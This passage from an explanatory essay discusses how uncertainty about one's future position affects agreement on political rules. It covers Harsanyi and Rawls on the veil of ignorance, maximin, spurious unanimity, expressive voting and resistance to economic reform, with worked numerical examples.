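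Simple majority is not always the best rule, even when there is full symmetry between people and between the two options. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that another rule can give everyone a better expected outcome if people's preferences are correlated. Suppose that whenever the households split three to two, each household in the minority cares twice as much about the outcome as each household in the majority. Adopting a proposal by three votes to two then gives the supporters a total gain of 3 and the opponents a total loss of 4. Since no household knows which side of such a split it will be on, every household would expect to do better under a rule that requires four votes.

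Choosing a rule early also doesn't help much if people can easily replace it later. Once they learn their leanings, those who favour change will want to lower the threshold. A rule that suited everyone in advance will last only if it is self-stable or if replacing it requires more votes than those people have.

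## Choosing with one's identity hidden, in Harsanyi and Rawls

In the pooling example, coastal voters with a 60% chance of being rich refuse to share because they know a little about their own prospects. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls remove that knowledge by asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were. They wanted to work out which arrangements are morally right, while Buchanan and Tullock wanted to explain when actual people agree. Harsanyi and Rawls reached different answers.

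### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi (1953) made his case in a two-page paper, *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that its core, now known as the impartial observer theorem, fills only a few lines. Harsanyi (1975) restated the case more fully in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*. A man who prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist, and would be at best a minor official under socialism, is expressing a personal preference. He makes a moral judgement if he chooses without knowing his place in either system, or seriously tries to choose as if he did not know it.

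The argument then has three steps:

1. In a society of *n* people, the chooser assumes that he has the same probability, 1/*n*, of taking each person's place.
2. Taking a person's place means acquiring that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. He therefore values the first place at *u*₁, its utility to the person who occupies it, the second at *u*₂, and so on.
3. He prefers the society that gives him the highest expected utility.

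A chooser with an equal chance of being any of the *n* people in a society has an expected utility of *u*₁/*n* + *u*₂/*n* + … + *u*ₙ/*n*, which is the society's average utility. If he is rational, he therefore ranks societies by average utility.

In the pooling example, average utility is 8 without the pool and 8.25 with it. A coastal voter who is certain to be rich has a personal preference against the pool but, on Harsanyi's definition, a moral preference for it. She has to set aside her actual odds when forming the moral preference.

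Harsanyi justifies the equal chances in two ways. One is the principle of indifference, under which a person with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The other is the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. If the moral principle is the real reason, the gamble is only a way to picture impartiality, and a person who knew who he was could calculate the same average.

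### The theorem of 1955

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, added a separate result, the aggregation theorem, which doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* sets out its two main premises. The first is that each individual's evaluation of gambles and the moral evaluation of them all follow expected utility theory. The second is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. Harsanyi concludes that the moral evaluation must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

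Suppose a coin toss will give either the baker or the steelworker a utility of 10 and the other man 0, while the alternative gives each man 5 for certain. Each has an expected utility of 5 either way, so by the second premise the two options are equally good. Someone who thinks the certain 5 is better because it avoids an unequal result has to give up one of the premises.

The weights can differ, so the baker's utility could count twice as much as the steelworker's. An online essay, *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, observes that one could add an assumption of equality, but that Harsanyi thought this unnecessary. A chooser with an equal chance of being either man already gives them equal weight. The 1955 theorem is about how to evaluate outcomes, and it gives the coastal voters no reason to expect to agree with the inland voters.

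### Whose utility counts for how much?

Averaging utilities makes sense only if one person's utility is comparable with another's. Economists infer a person's utilities from his choices among gambles, and doubling all of his utilities would imply the same choices. Suppose one rule gives the baker a utility of 10 and the steelworker 6, an average of 8, and another gives them 7 and 8, an average of 7.5, so the first rule looks better. If the steelworker's numbers double, the averages become 11 and 11.5, and the second rule looks better, though neither man's choices would change.

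Harsanyi replies that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. If the baker had the steelworker's biology and life history, he would have the steelworker's preferences too. Comparing the two men is therefore like comparing two conditions in which one man might live. Harsanyi admits that people will make mistakes because they know too little about these laws, but points out that they make such comparisons every day, as when they decide which relative most needs their time. These comparisons have to use the other people's preferences, so someone judging whether a dormitory's menu has too much fish has to ask whether the students like fish.

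Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, thinks Harsanyi misunderstands what people are trying to achieve when they choose. People normally evaluate a gamble by their own aims, but Harsanyi's chooser has none and accepts each person's satisfaction as good by that person's standards. A devout believer, however, may regard a contented life without his faith as a terrible outcome. Rawls's choosers do not know what their deepest aims are, but they know that they have some and want to protect them.

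This objection is strong when religion or a way of life is at stake, but weaker when income is, because Rawls accepts that people value basic resources in comparable ways. Buchanan and Tullock avoid it, since each of their voters judges a rule by his own tastes and by its effect on himself.

Rawls also doubts that choices among gambles should have any place in a theory of justice, because they reflect attitudes to risk. Harsanyi answers that they reveal how much people care about things. If a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000, Harsanyi infers that $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to him as $5. But the man might just enjoy lotteries, and we can't tell from his purchase alone which explanation is right.

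### What Rawls's choosers know

Rawls calls his imagined situation the original position. The people in it choose principles for their society's main institutions, such as its constitution and its system of property. Rawls assumes they do not know their class, talents, religion, plans for life or attitude to risk. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do know the general facts of economics and psychology, and they know that resources are moderately scarce and that people make conflicting claims on them.

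In Rawls's account, the parties want to do well for themselves and feel neither benevolence nor envy towards one another. Since they do not know their aims, they compare principles by the "primary goods" each would give them, which are useful for almost any plan of life: liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

Harsanyi's chooser doesn't know which member of the society he is, but may know everything else about it, including what each member wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains why Rawls hides more. People in a segregated society may have grown up with racial prejudices, and a chooser who weighs all existing desires equally will count those prejudices too.

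Rawls argues that people in the original position would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties and takes priority over the second. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society, a condition called the difference principle.

Rawls's simplest argument for the difference principle starts from equality. Nobody in the original position can expect more than an equal share or has a reason to accept less, so everyone begins by proposing equal division. But if higher pay for engineers would increase production enough to make even the poorest people better off, choosers who feel no envy have no reason to forbid it. Because the choosers began from equal shares, those who gain least from an inequality can in effect veto it, and they will accept it only if it makes them better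 off.

### Why Rawls withholds probabilities

Rawls also connects the difference principle with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. People would choose a society this way if an enemy were going to assign them their places in it. Rawls does not assume such an enemy exists, and he says that maximin is a poor guide to most decisions. He thinks it becomes reasonable when the chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities, cares very little about gaining more than what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options.

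To illustrate maximin, Rawls gives three options with different results in three possible circumstances, in hundreds of dollars. The first pays −7, 8 or 12, the second −8, 7 or 14, and the third 5, 6 or 8. Under maximin, one chooses the third, because its worst result is a gain of 5 while the worst result of each of the others is a loss. The example does not distinguish maximin from choosing the highest average, because the third option also averages 6.3, against 4.3 for each of the others.

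Rawls thinks that his choosers should not follow Harsanyi in treating every place in society as equally likely, because they would be taking a very large risk with no evidence for those odds. They cannot list the kinds of society they might live in. They must also be able to justify the choice to their descendants, and people are more reluctant to gamble with their descendants' lives than with their own.

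Rawls considers one way the odds might rest on facts. The economist F. Y. Edgeworth argued that self-interested people would agree to let policy maximize total utility, because each could expect to gain overall across many decisions. Rawls answers that this holds only if the effects of each decision are small and temporary, and if either people move between social positions more or less at random or some mechanism spreads the benefits evenly over time. But if a country ends its long-standing tariffs on imported food, for example, landowners may fall behind industrialists permanently.

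This is also a serious objection to Buchanan and Tullock, who assume that each person will sometimes be in the winning group and sometimes in the losing one. Rawls concludes that Edgeworth's argument works at best for lesser questions of policy, whereas Buchanan and Tullock expect uncertainty to help most with lasting, general rules.

### Three societies

Suppose someone must choose which of three societies to enter and is equally likely to occupy any of the three places in it. Incomes are in thousands a year.

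| Society | Incomes in the three places | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 8, 20, 32 | 8 | 20 |
| C | 11, 15, 19 | 11 | 15 |

A chooser who follows maximin picks A, and one who wants the highest average income picks B. A third chooser might want the highest average among societies where nobody earns less than 10. She rejects B because someone there earns 8, and picks C. Experimenters have since offered groups of people very similar choices.

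Harsanyi's chooser maximizes average utility, so his decision depends on how quickly the value of extra income to him falls as his income rises. The next table gives the certainty equivalent of each society for four choosers with different utility functions.

| Utility of an income *x* | Society A | Society B | Society C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 12 | 20 | 15 | B |
| √*x* | 12 | 18.7 | 14.8 | B |
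| −1/*x*² | 12 | 12.5 | 13.9 | C |
| −1/*x*¹³ | 12 | 8.7 | 11.95 | A |

Rawls suggests that, once people appreciate the hazards of the original position, reasonable risk aversion might bring average utility very close to the difference principle in practice. In this example, risk aversion would have to be extraordinary to do that. The chooser in the last row would take a sure 10.6 over a coin toss between 10 and a billion. The chooser in the third row is already very cautious, since she would take a sure 14.2 over the same toss, but she still picks C.

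Rawls answers examples of this kind when he considers the complaint that his principle would forbid a gain of a billion dollars for the rich if it cost the poorest a penny. He replies that such choices do not arise in real societies with equal liberties and fair opportunity. A similar reply applies to the three societies. If the people in C who earn 15 and 19 each gave 1 to the poorest person, the incomes would become 13, 14 and 18, and a maximin chooser would prefer C to A. She would choose A only if the transfer were impossible or would shrink total income too much.

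That makes the difference principle less extreme in practice than it sounds, but it does not explain why maximin would be right when the transfer is impossible.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi criticized maximin in 1975 with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers. The job in New York is dull and badly paid, and the one in Chicago is excellent but requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash. A person who follows maximin must therefore stay in New York, no matter how safe the flight is or how much better the Chicago job is, and could never cross a street for the same reason.

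Rawls had already conceded that maximin is unsuitable for ordinary decisions, so he and Harsanyi disagree over whether the original position is different. Harsanyi argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities, at least implicitly. Suppose a person can choose one of two bets, which pay $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be silly, since they cost nothing. If he takes the first, he acts as if the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, a person who follows maximin acts as if he were almost certain to be the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi sees no justification for that belief.

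He also argues that Rawls's point about descendants applies in reverse, because anyone who is not worst off could complain that an ancestor gave the worst-off too much priority. This is a good reply if the choosers are deciding how to bet. It is less effective against Rawls's claim that some outcomes are so bad that nobody should risk them based on a probability that no evidence supports.

Harsanyi's other examples concern the difference principle itself. In one of them, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is worse off, although the otherwise healthy patient would benefit far more. Rawls replied that maximin was "a macro not a micro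 principle", meant for a society's institutions, not a doctor's decisions. Harsanyi answered that a national health service faces the same decision for hundreds of thousands of patients, and that moral principles should not change with the number of people involved.

Harsanyi is right that scale alone makes no difference. But the medical case is an awkward test of the difference principle, because the principle compares people's shares of primary goods, and Rawls does not list health among them.

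Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, wrote that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things", though critics often combined them. He defended the standard with reasons that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons are sound, the Chicago job example is not an objection to the difference principle, though the medical example still might be.

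### The strains of commitment

Rawls's stronger defence depends on the difference between a choice and an agreement. A gambler can take a chance while intending to escape the consequences if he loses, but people who make an agreement in good faith must have reason to believe that they will keep it even if the worst happens to them. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. He concludes that people in the original position cannot agree to a principle if it carries a real possibility of an outcome they could not accept.

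The principle of average utility may require some people to have worse lives so that others gain more. Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that he would have chosen the average principle even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. Pointing out that he never took that risk would not refute him, because nobody has ever been in the original position. Rawls replies that people in that position would reject the slaveholder's principle because they could not be confident of keeping an agreement that might make them slaves.

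This argument rules out some options but doesn't establish maximin. If nobody could tolerate an income of 8, it rules out B. But if people can live on 11, it gives them no reason to prefer A to C, and a guaranteed minimum of 10 would meet the concern equally well. To reach the difference principle, Rawls also needs his claim that people care very little about what they might gain above the minimum. But a person choosing between 12 and an even chance of 15 or 19 may well care about the difference.

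People at the top face strains too. Someone who would earn 19 in C earns 12 in A, so that another person can have 12 instead of 11. Rawls admits that any principle may demand large sacrifices from someone. He expects citizens of a just society to develop a sense of justice that makes them willing to support it. Harsanyi doubts that a whole society can stay so public-spirited for long, and observes that people have usually managed it only for short periods, such as during revolutions and popular wars.

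### Imagined ignorance and real uncertainty

Nobody in the original position can hold out for a better deal, as the third farmer did over the bridge, because nobody knows which terms would favour him. Rawls also gives all the choosers the same information and powers of reasoning, so the same arguments convince them all. He says that one can view the agreement "from the standpoint of one person selected at random", because everyone else would prefer the same principles as that person.

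Rawls's choosers therefore agree because of how he describes them, and their agreement is not evidence that different people can agree. It also depends on their reasoning alike. If Harsanyi and Rawls went behind the veil themselves, they would have the same information but could still choose different societies. Once the choosers are identical, the only remaining question is how one person should reason when he does not know who he is.

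Buchanan and Tullock let people know their own trades, tastes and attitudes to risk, so one coastal voter who likes risk can block the pool. Rawls prevents this by hiding people's attitudes to risk from them. He shares their view of the underlying problem, since he thinks that people with full information could agree unanimously on only a few obvious cases. But real voters can only imagine the ignorance he describes. A coastal voter with a 60% chance of being rich may accept that she would have chosen the pool behind a complete veil and still vote against it. Philosophers dispute whether her imagined consent gives her any obligation.

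Even Rawls's veil leaves a conflict of interest between generations. His choosers do not know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. They could therefore agree to save nothing for later generations. Rawls prevents this by assuming that they care about their descendants, or by having them choose only principles they would want earlier generations to have followed. Harsanyi calls the assumption about descendants ad hoc, because the choosers are self-interested in every other respect.

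Real uncertainty is similarly incomplete. A contributor to Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan as Political Philosopher* points out that people deciding on pension rules know their own ages and can often predict whether they will gain or lose.

According to the same essay, Buchanan felt an affinity with Rawls despite their considerable ideological differences, and Rawls respected him in return. Both believed that rules have authority because people would choose them under suitable conditions, not because someone has independently discovered that they are correct. But Rawls wanted principles that hold whatever a society's present arrangements are, whereas Buchanan started from those arrangements and looked for changes that everyone would accept. The landowner in King's example can therefore veto the land reform in Buchanan's scheme, while in Rawls's original position he would not know that he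 owned any land.

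## What people still disagree about when their positions are uncertain

The coastal and inland voters accept the income pool at even odds partly because, in the example, they have the same tastes and beliefs. Real voters can be just as unsure of their future incomes and still disagree about how the pool would affect the economy, whether it is just, how much risk is worth taking and how likely each group is to be rich. They can also agree for reasons that contradict each other, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that the rule will benefit them all.

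### Beliefs about how rules work

Vanberg and Buchanan (1989), in *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, distinguish what a person wants from rules (his constitutional interests) from what he believes rules will do (his constitutional theories). Economists usually combine the two in the word "preferences". Uncertainty about their positions brings people's interests closer together but doesn't change their theories. People can settle a conflict of interests by contract, on terms that serve each of them, but they can settle a conflict of theories only by dialogue, in which one side may persuade the other.

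Suppose that everyone has an even chance of being rich, and that each voter accepts the pool if its expected utility is above 8. The pool will pay 68 if people go on working as before, but only 58, which has a utility of 7.62, if a guaranteed income makes them work less. A voter should then accept the pool if she thinks the chance that people will work less is below about 39%. Someone who puts that chance at 10% accepts the pool and someone who puts it at 60% rejects it, even though they want the same thing.

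Evidence can help settle a disagreement about theories, but one trial may not be enough. Suppose a province tries out the pool and people there work less, a result that is three times as likely if the pessimistic theory is right as if it is wrong. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, the optimist's probability that the pessimistic theory is right rises from 10% to 25%, and the pessimist's rises from 60% to 82%. Neither changes her vote, and their estimates are now further apart. A second trial with the same result would raise the optimist's estimate to 50%, and the two would then agree to reject the pool, but people writing a constitution rarely get two trials.

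*Rationality, uncertainty, and unanimity* (2020) raises a more general objection. It models people who maximize expected utility, must agree unanimously and are unsure how society works, and it adds the requirement that they revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule. The paper concludes that social contract arguments fail to justify their conclusions insofar as they fit this model. This objection matters more for the view that hypothetical agreement proves a rule is right than for the claim that real people will agree more easily.

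The veil does help Vanberg and Buchanan's dialogue somewhat. A coastal voter who knows she will be rich has a reason to say that the pool would ruin the economy, whether or not she believes it. If she doesn't know whether she will be rich, she has more reason to want to find out whether it would.

Discussion can also remove the uncertainty that made people willing to agree. In *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024), two factions on a committee must both approve a project, and while they wait they gradually learn which of them it will benefit. They can approve it only while that is uncertain enough. An inquiry into how a rule works often reveals this sort of information, so a committee that studies the pool for long enough may settle its dispute over theories but also learn who stands to gain, which would end its agreement on interests.

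### Moral and religious convictions

Someone who does not know whether she will be rich or poor in thirty years may still be sure that the state should not pay for religious schools. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, argue that even behind Rawls's veil, which removes disputes that come from self-interest, deeper moral disagreements remain and take on a different structure.

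Money can't settle disagreements about principle in the usual way. Two people who each want the larger part of a surplus can split it, but a person who opposes religious schools on principle would have to give up that principle to accept payment for her vote.

Econlib (2014) argues that people must agree on which circumstances are morally objectionable before they can decide which facts the veil of ignorance should hide. An egalitarian and a libertarian don't agree on this, because the egalitarian objects to inequality and the libertarian objects to forced equality. The post grants that slavery is hard to defend from behind a veil, but few people today need a veil to reject slavery.

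Rawls would answer that his choosers do not know their own convictions and compare only primary goods, such as income and liberties. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that these goods would have to be neutral between ways of life, and that the veil cannot make them so. Income is far more useful to a merchant than to a monk who has taken a vow of poverty. The monk can refuse the extra money, but he still has to live in a society whose rules are designed to produce it.

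Uncertainty can still help people with firm convictions agree on rules if they don't know whether their side will prevail. Suppose one of two churches will eventually become strong enough to make itself the official religion. Each church values winning at 10, losing to its rival at 0, and a rule of toleration at 7. A church accepts toleration if its chance of winning is below 70%, so both accept if each has between a 30% and a 70% chance. That range is much wider than the 44% to 56% in the pooling example.

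But suppose both churches value toleration at only 4, because they consider the free spread of error almost as bad as persecution. Each will now accept toleration only if its own chance of winning is below 40%. The two chances add up to 100%, so they can't both be that low. In this example, uncertainty brings agreement only among people who value toleration at 5 or more, halfway between victory and defeat. Greater uncertainty about who will win makes no difference to people who value it less.

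Muldoon and his co-authors propose using consensus models to resolve the remaining disagreements. In the best-known model, by the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, each person gives some weight to everyone's judgement, including their own, and moves to the weighted average. They repeat this until they agree. Suppose a believer wants 30% of a cultural budget to go to churches and a secular citizen wants none to. The believer gives the secular citizen's view a weight of 20%, and the secular citizen gives the believer's view 40%. After one round, the believer wants 24% and the secular citizen 12%. After two, they want 21.6% and 16.8%, and they eventually agree on 20%.

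This works because each respects the other's judgement to some degree. If the believer gives no weight to the secular citizen, who continues to give him 40%, the process ends at the believer's original 30%. A stubborn person gets everything he wants, much as the third farmer hoped to by refusing to pay for the bridge. The model describes how people could reach a compromise if they already respect each other.

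### Attitudes to risk

Vanberg's general answer to critics who find conflict behind the veil of ignorance is that it "transforms potential interpersonal conflicts into intrapersonal ones" (written in 1994 and quoted on a University of Freiburg course forum). A coastal voter who might end up rich or poor has to weigh the interests of both groups in her own mind instead of fighting an inland voter over them. Someone who has to do this is unlikely to back a rule that ruins either group, but two people who each weigh both sides carefully can still choose different rules.

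Harsanyi and Rawls drew different principles from the veil of ignorance by making different assumptions about risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position between theirs, as Stefánsson (2019) recounts in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*. The kind of chooser she has in mind might give the worse of two equally likely places a weight of three quarters instead of one half. In the pooling example, this chooser would value the gamble at ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 10 = 7, not 8, and would be much keener on the pool. Weithman replies in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that Buchak's use of equal chances and her hypothesis about attitudes to risk are both untenable.

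The popular idea that a thicker veil of uncertainty leads to more redistribution holds only for people with certain attitudes to risk. Voigt (2015) asks in *Veilonomics* whether the connection exists at all. After surveying theoretical, experimental and empirical work, he finds the central conjectures about veils unsatisfactory.

Müller (1999), in *Brauchen wir einen Schleier der Unkenntnis?* ("Do we need a veil of ignorance?"), studies people who choose rules for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if no one did. He finds that people behind a veil, who don't know their positions, may unanimously choose a rule that discriminates or fail to agree at all, while people who know their positions will reach a fair agreement.

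For example, two sisters will inherit two farms that draw on the same underground water, and they do not yet know who will get which.

| Rule | Income of the hill farm | Income of the valley farm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so both pump freely | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both limit pumping | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the valley farm limits pumping | 14 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Only the hill farm limits pumping | 1 | 14 | 7.5 |

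If the sisters care only about average income, both prefer a rule that restricts one farm over a rule that restricts both. If they already know which farms they will get, the sister who would have an income of 1 under the one-farm rule vetoes it, since she would have 3 with no rule. The rule that restricts both farms is then the only one that both sisters prefer to no rule.

The sisters may also fail to agree behind the veil. Suppose one sister values income at its square root. To her, the equal rule is worth 2.45 and a one-sided rule 2.37, so she prefers the equal rule, while her sister prefers a one-sided rule. *Das vertragstheoretische Argument in der Ökonomik* ("The contractarian argument in economics"; Müller, 2000) includes a ten-person case in which two groups with different preferences cannot agree on any rule.

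The discrimination in this example would disappear if the rule could include compensation. If the valley farm alone limits its pumping and the hill farm pays it 6.5, each sister gets 7.5 for certain, which both prefer to the equal rule. The easy agreement between sisters who know which farm is theirs also depends on having so few rules to choose from. If another rule gave the hill farm 9 and the valley farm 4, both would still do better than with no rule, but they would have to bargain over which rule to adopt. Müller asks why people so often struggle to agree if agreement is so easy when they know their positions, and his book offers a "partial rehabilitation" of the veil.

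### Odds that nobody can state

When nobody knows the odds, both groups may overestimate their own prospects. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of being rich when the true chance is 50%, both refuse to pool their resources, even though pooling would have served them better than the gamble.

Unequal shares made a deal possible when both groups agreed that the coast had a 60% chance. They cannot do so here, because each group now wants a sure income of at least 70.6 to give up the gamble. That requires about 141 in total, but the two incomes add up to only 136.

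A smaller pool can still win both groups' votes. If whichever group is rich hands over 6 per person instead of 32, the incomes are 94 and 42. Each group values this at 8.41, a little more than the 8.40 it expects without any transfer. At the true odds, the small pool gives each group just over a third of the benefit of the full one. Partial insurance is therefore easier to agree on than complete insurance when both sides are overconfident.

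People may also decline to settle on a single probability. Economists call a preference for known odds over unknown ones ambiguity aversion. For example, a person may prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Stefánsson says this is the most commonly observed attitude to unknown odds and seems reasonable. He argues that behind a veil it supports a version of egalitarianism that is quite different in logical form from the principles of Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak.

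Uncertainty about the odds can also make people more willing to accept the pool. Suppose voters know only that the coast's chance of being rich is between 40% and 80%, and each judges the gamble by the odds least favourable to her. The coastal voter assumes 40% and values the gamble at 7.6. The inland voter assumes that her own side has only a 20% chance and values it at 6.8. Both accept the pool, although a coastal voter who took the midpoint of 60% would refuse it. Deep uncertainty can therefore make agreement easier than moderate uncertainty does, but only if people know what the pool will pay. If they fear that it could pay as little as 50, which is worth 7.07, the coastal voter refuses it.

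### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose the pool already exists, and each group again believes it has a 60% chance of being rich. Both groups value abolishing the pool at 8.4 and keeping it at 8.25, so they vote unanimously to abolish it. In effect, a coastal voter and an inland voter who were each guaranteed 68 under the pool have bet 32 against each other on who will be rich.

No shared estimate of the coast's chance would make this bet better than the pool for both voters. If that chance is *p*, the coastal voter's expected utility is 6 + 4*p* and the inland voter's is 10 − 4*p*. These add up to 16 for any *p*, while the pool gives the two voters a total of 16.49. An observer can therefore conclude that at least one voter is making a mistake, but can't tell which.

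In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) gave the name "spurious unanimity" to agreement between people whose reasons differ. He criticizes the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Harsanyi relied on a version of this principle in his 1955 theorem. Mongin argues that when people's reasons conflict, the fact that they share a preference has no moral weight, even if each person has good reasons for it.

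Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At 85%, a gentleman's expected utility from the duel is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10, so both want to fight. If they agreed on the odds, their expected utilities would add up to −4, whatever those odds were. Gilboa and his co-authors argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the gentlemen's agreement, but they don't argue that society should forbid it.

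Voters can easily agree on a constitutional rule while expecting opposite effects from it. Everyone might support a balanced-budget rule, half because they expect it to shrink the state and half because they expect it to force through the taxes that public services need, and one half will be disappointed.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, distinguish trades that rest on different tastes, such as apples for oranges, from trades that rest on incompatible beliefs. Tastes can't be wrong, but incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one party is mistaken. They therefore propose that unanimous preference should count only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone.

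The vote to abolish the pool fails this test, because the coast would need its chance of being rich to be above 56%, and the inland group would need the coast's chance to be below 44%. A vote to create the pool passes, since at even odds it benefits both groups. It passes even if each group puts its own chance at only 40%, though they cannot both be right. The test is rather lenient, because it requires only that some shared belief would justify the agreement, and that belief may be far from the truth. If the coast's chance is actually 75%, for example, it loses by joining.

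The 2004 paper takes a stricter approach, counting unanimity only where people agree on the probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted combination of individual probabilities. With equal weights, the coast's estimate of 60% and the inland group's estimate of 40% give the coast an even chance, so society should keep the pool that both groups want to abolish. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses another restriction, introduced by Danan and co-authors in 2016, which requires society to respect unanimity if people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. If villagers all want to stay dry and all favour a higher dyke, society should build it, even if some fear storms and others fear melting snow.

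Even when people agree on the odds, they may do so only because they have different private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes this problem, which Mongin and Pivato call complementary ignorance. Suppose the coast will be rich if surveys of its harbour and an inland mine are both good or both bad, and the inland region will be rich otherwise. Each group has seen only its own survey, so each puts its chance of being rich at 50%, and both vote for the pool. If they compared surveys, they would know which group was going to be rich, and that group would vote no. Their agreement is hard to dismiss as worthless, though, because both groups would also have wanted the pool before anyone carried out the surveys.

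How much this damages Buchanan's position depends on what he uses consent for. Vanberg distinguishes two strands in Buchanan's work, one about what makes political arrangements legitimate and one about how they can benefit everyone. On legitimacy, Buchanan can still say that the groups are entitled to abolish their pool, because they are the ones who must live without it. Mongin likewise thinks that spurious unanimity is a problem for democratic sovereignty but not a reason to give it up. But Buchanan and Tullock also treated unanimous consent as a measure of improvement, and it can serve as one only if the beliefs of the people consenting could all be true together.

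### Votes with little at stake

Everything so far assumes that people vote for the rule they expect to serve them best or think is right. But voters in a large electorate have little reason to work out which rule that is, since a single vote almost never decides the result. They may instead vote expressively, to show loyalty to a party, a faith or an ideal. According to *Expressive and Instrumental Voting*, Brennan and Hamlin observed in 2002 that people also vote this way on constitutions.

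Behind a veil of uncertainty, voters are more likely to choose the side they admire over the one that serves their interests. Suppose a vote has a one in a thousand chance of deciding a referendum. A voter who knows that the rule would cost him $500 can expect to save 50 cents by voting against it. If he doesn't know whether he will gain or lose, and expects to lose only $20 on balance, his vote is worth 2 cents to him. Even a slight pleasure in voting for the side he admires will outweigh that. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* concludes that the veil removes the benefits Buchanan hoped to get from unanimity, because such a vote is weak evidence that the rule will serve the voter.

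Although unanimity gives every voter a veto, a single vote decides the outcome only if everyone else says yes. With a million voters who are each 99.99% likely to approve, the chance that all of them do is far below one in a trillion. A protest vote then carries almost no risk for the voter, but it is still enough to block the rule for everyone. Mongin similarly notes that votes may not reflect preferences, since people with strategic reasons may unanimously elect a candidate whom some of them like least.

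Expressive voting can have good results, because people who enjoy supporting what they consider fair may vote for a more generous rule than would serve their own interests. But people may also enjoy voting against a group they despise, and uncertainty about their own incomes doesn't restrain them.

A small convention to write the rules would give each member a vote that matters. *Expressive and Instrumental Voting* warns that this brings back self-interest, because the few members can foresee their own place under the rules and may make themselves an oligarchy. The danger is greatest if they expect to govern afterwards. Members who must return to ordinary life know less about how the rules will affect them, while each of their votes still counts.

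## When uncertainty blocks reform, and when agreement fails afterwards

Uncertainty can also defeat a change that most people would gain from. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that a majority may vote against a reform because people don't know how it will affect them, even though a majority would vote to keep it once it was in force. The result doesn't depend on voters being irrational, shortsighted or averse to risk.

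Rodrik (1996), in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, gives an example with 100 voters. A reform will raise the incomes of 51 people by 5 zlotys each and lower the incomes of the other 49 by 1 zloty each, for a net gain of 206 zlotys. If everyone knows how they will fare, the reform passes by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose only 49 of the gainers know they will gain. The other 51 people know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which, perhaps because nobody can tell yet whose skills will suit the new economy. Each of them expects to gain (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51, a loss of about 0.76 zlotys, so all 51 vote no and the reform fails.

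A majority can also approve a reform that will leave most people worse off. In an example from Fernandez and Rodrik, 10 people in 100 know that they will gain from a reform. Among the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. Because they don't know which group they will be in, each expects a gain of about 0.015 and votes yes. Afterwards 70 people find that they have lost, and they can repeal the reform at the next vote. But when voters reject a reform, they don't learn who would have gained, so they have no reason to change their minds. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours existing arrangements.

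The prospect of repeal can defeat a reform. Suppose a worker has to spend 3 on retraining to earn an extra 2 a year. She will support the reform if she expects it to last two years, but not if she expects voters to repeal it after one. Weingast (1994) treats such reversals as a form of "political risk" and argues that this risk often explains why groups oppose economically sound reforms.

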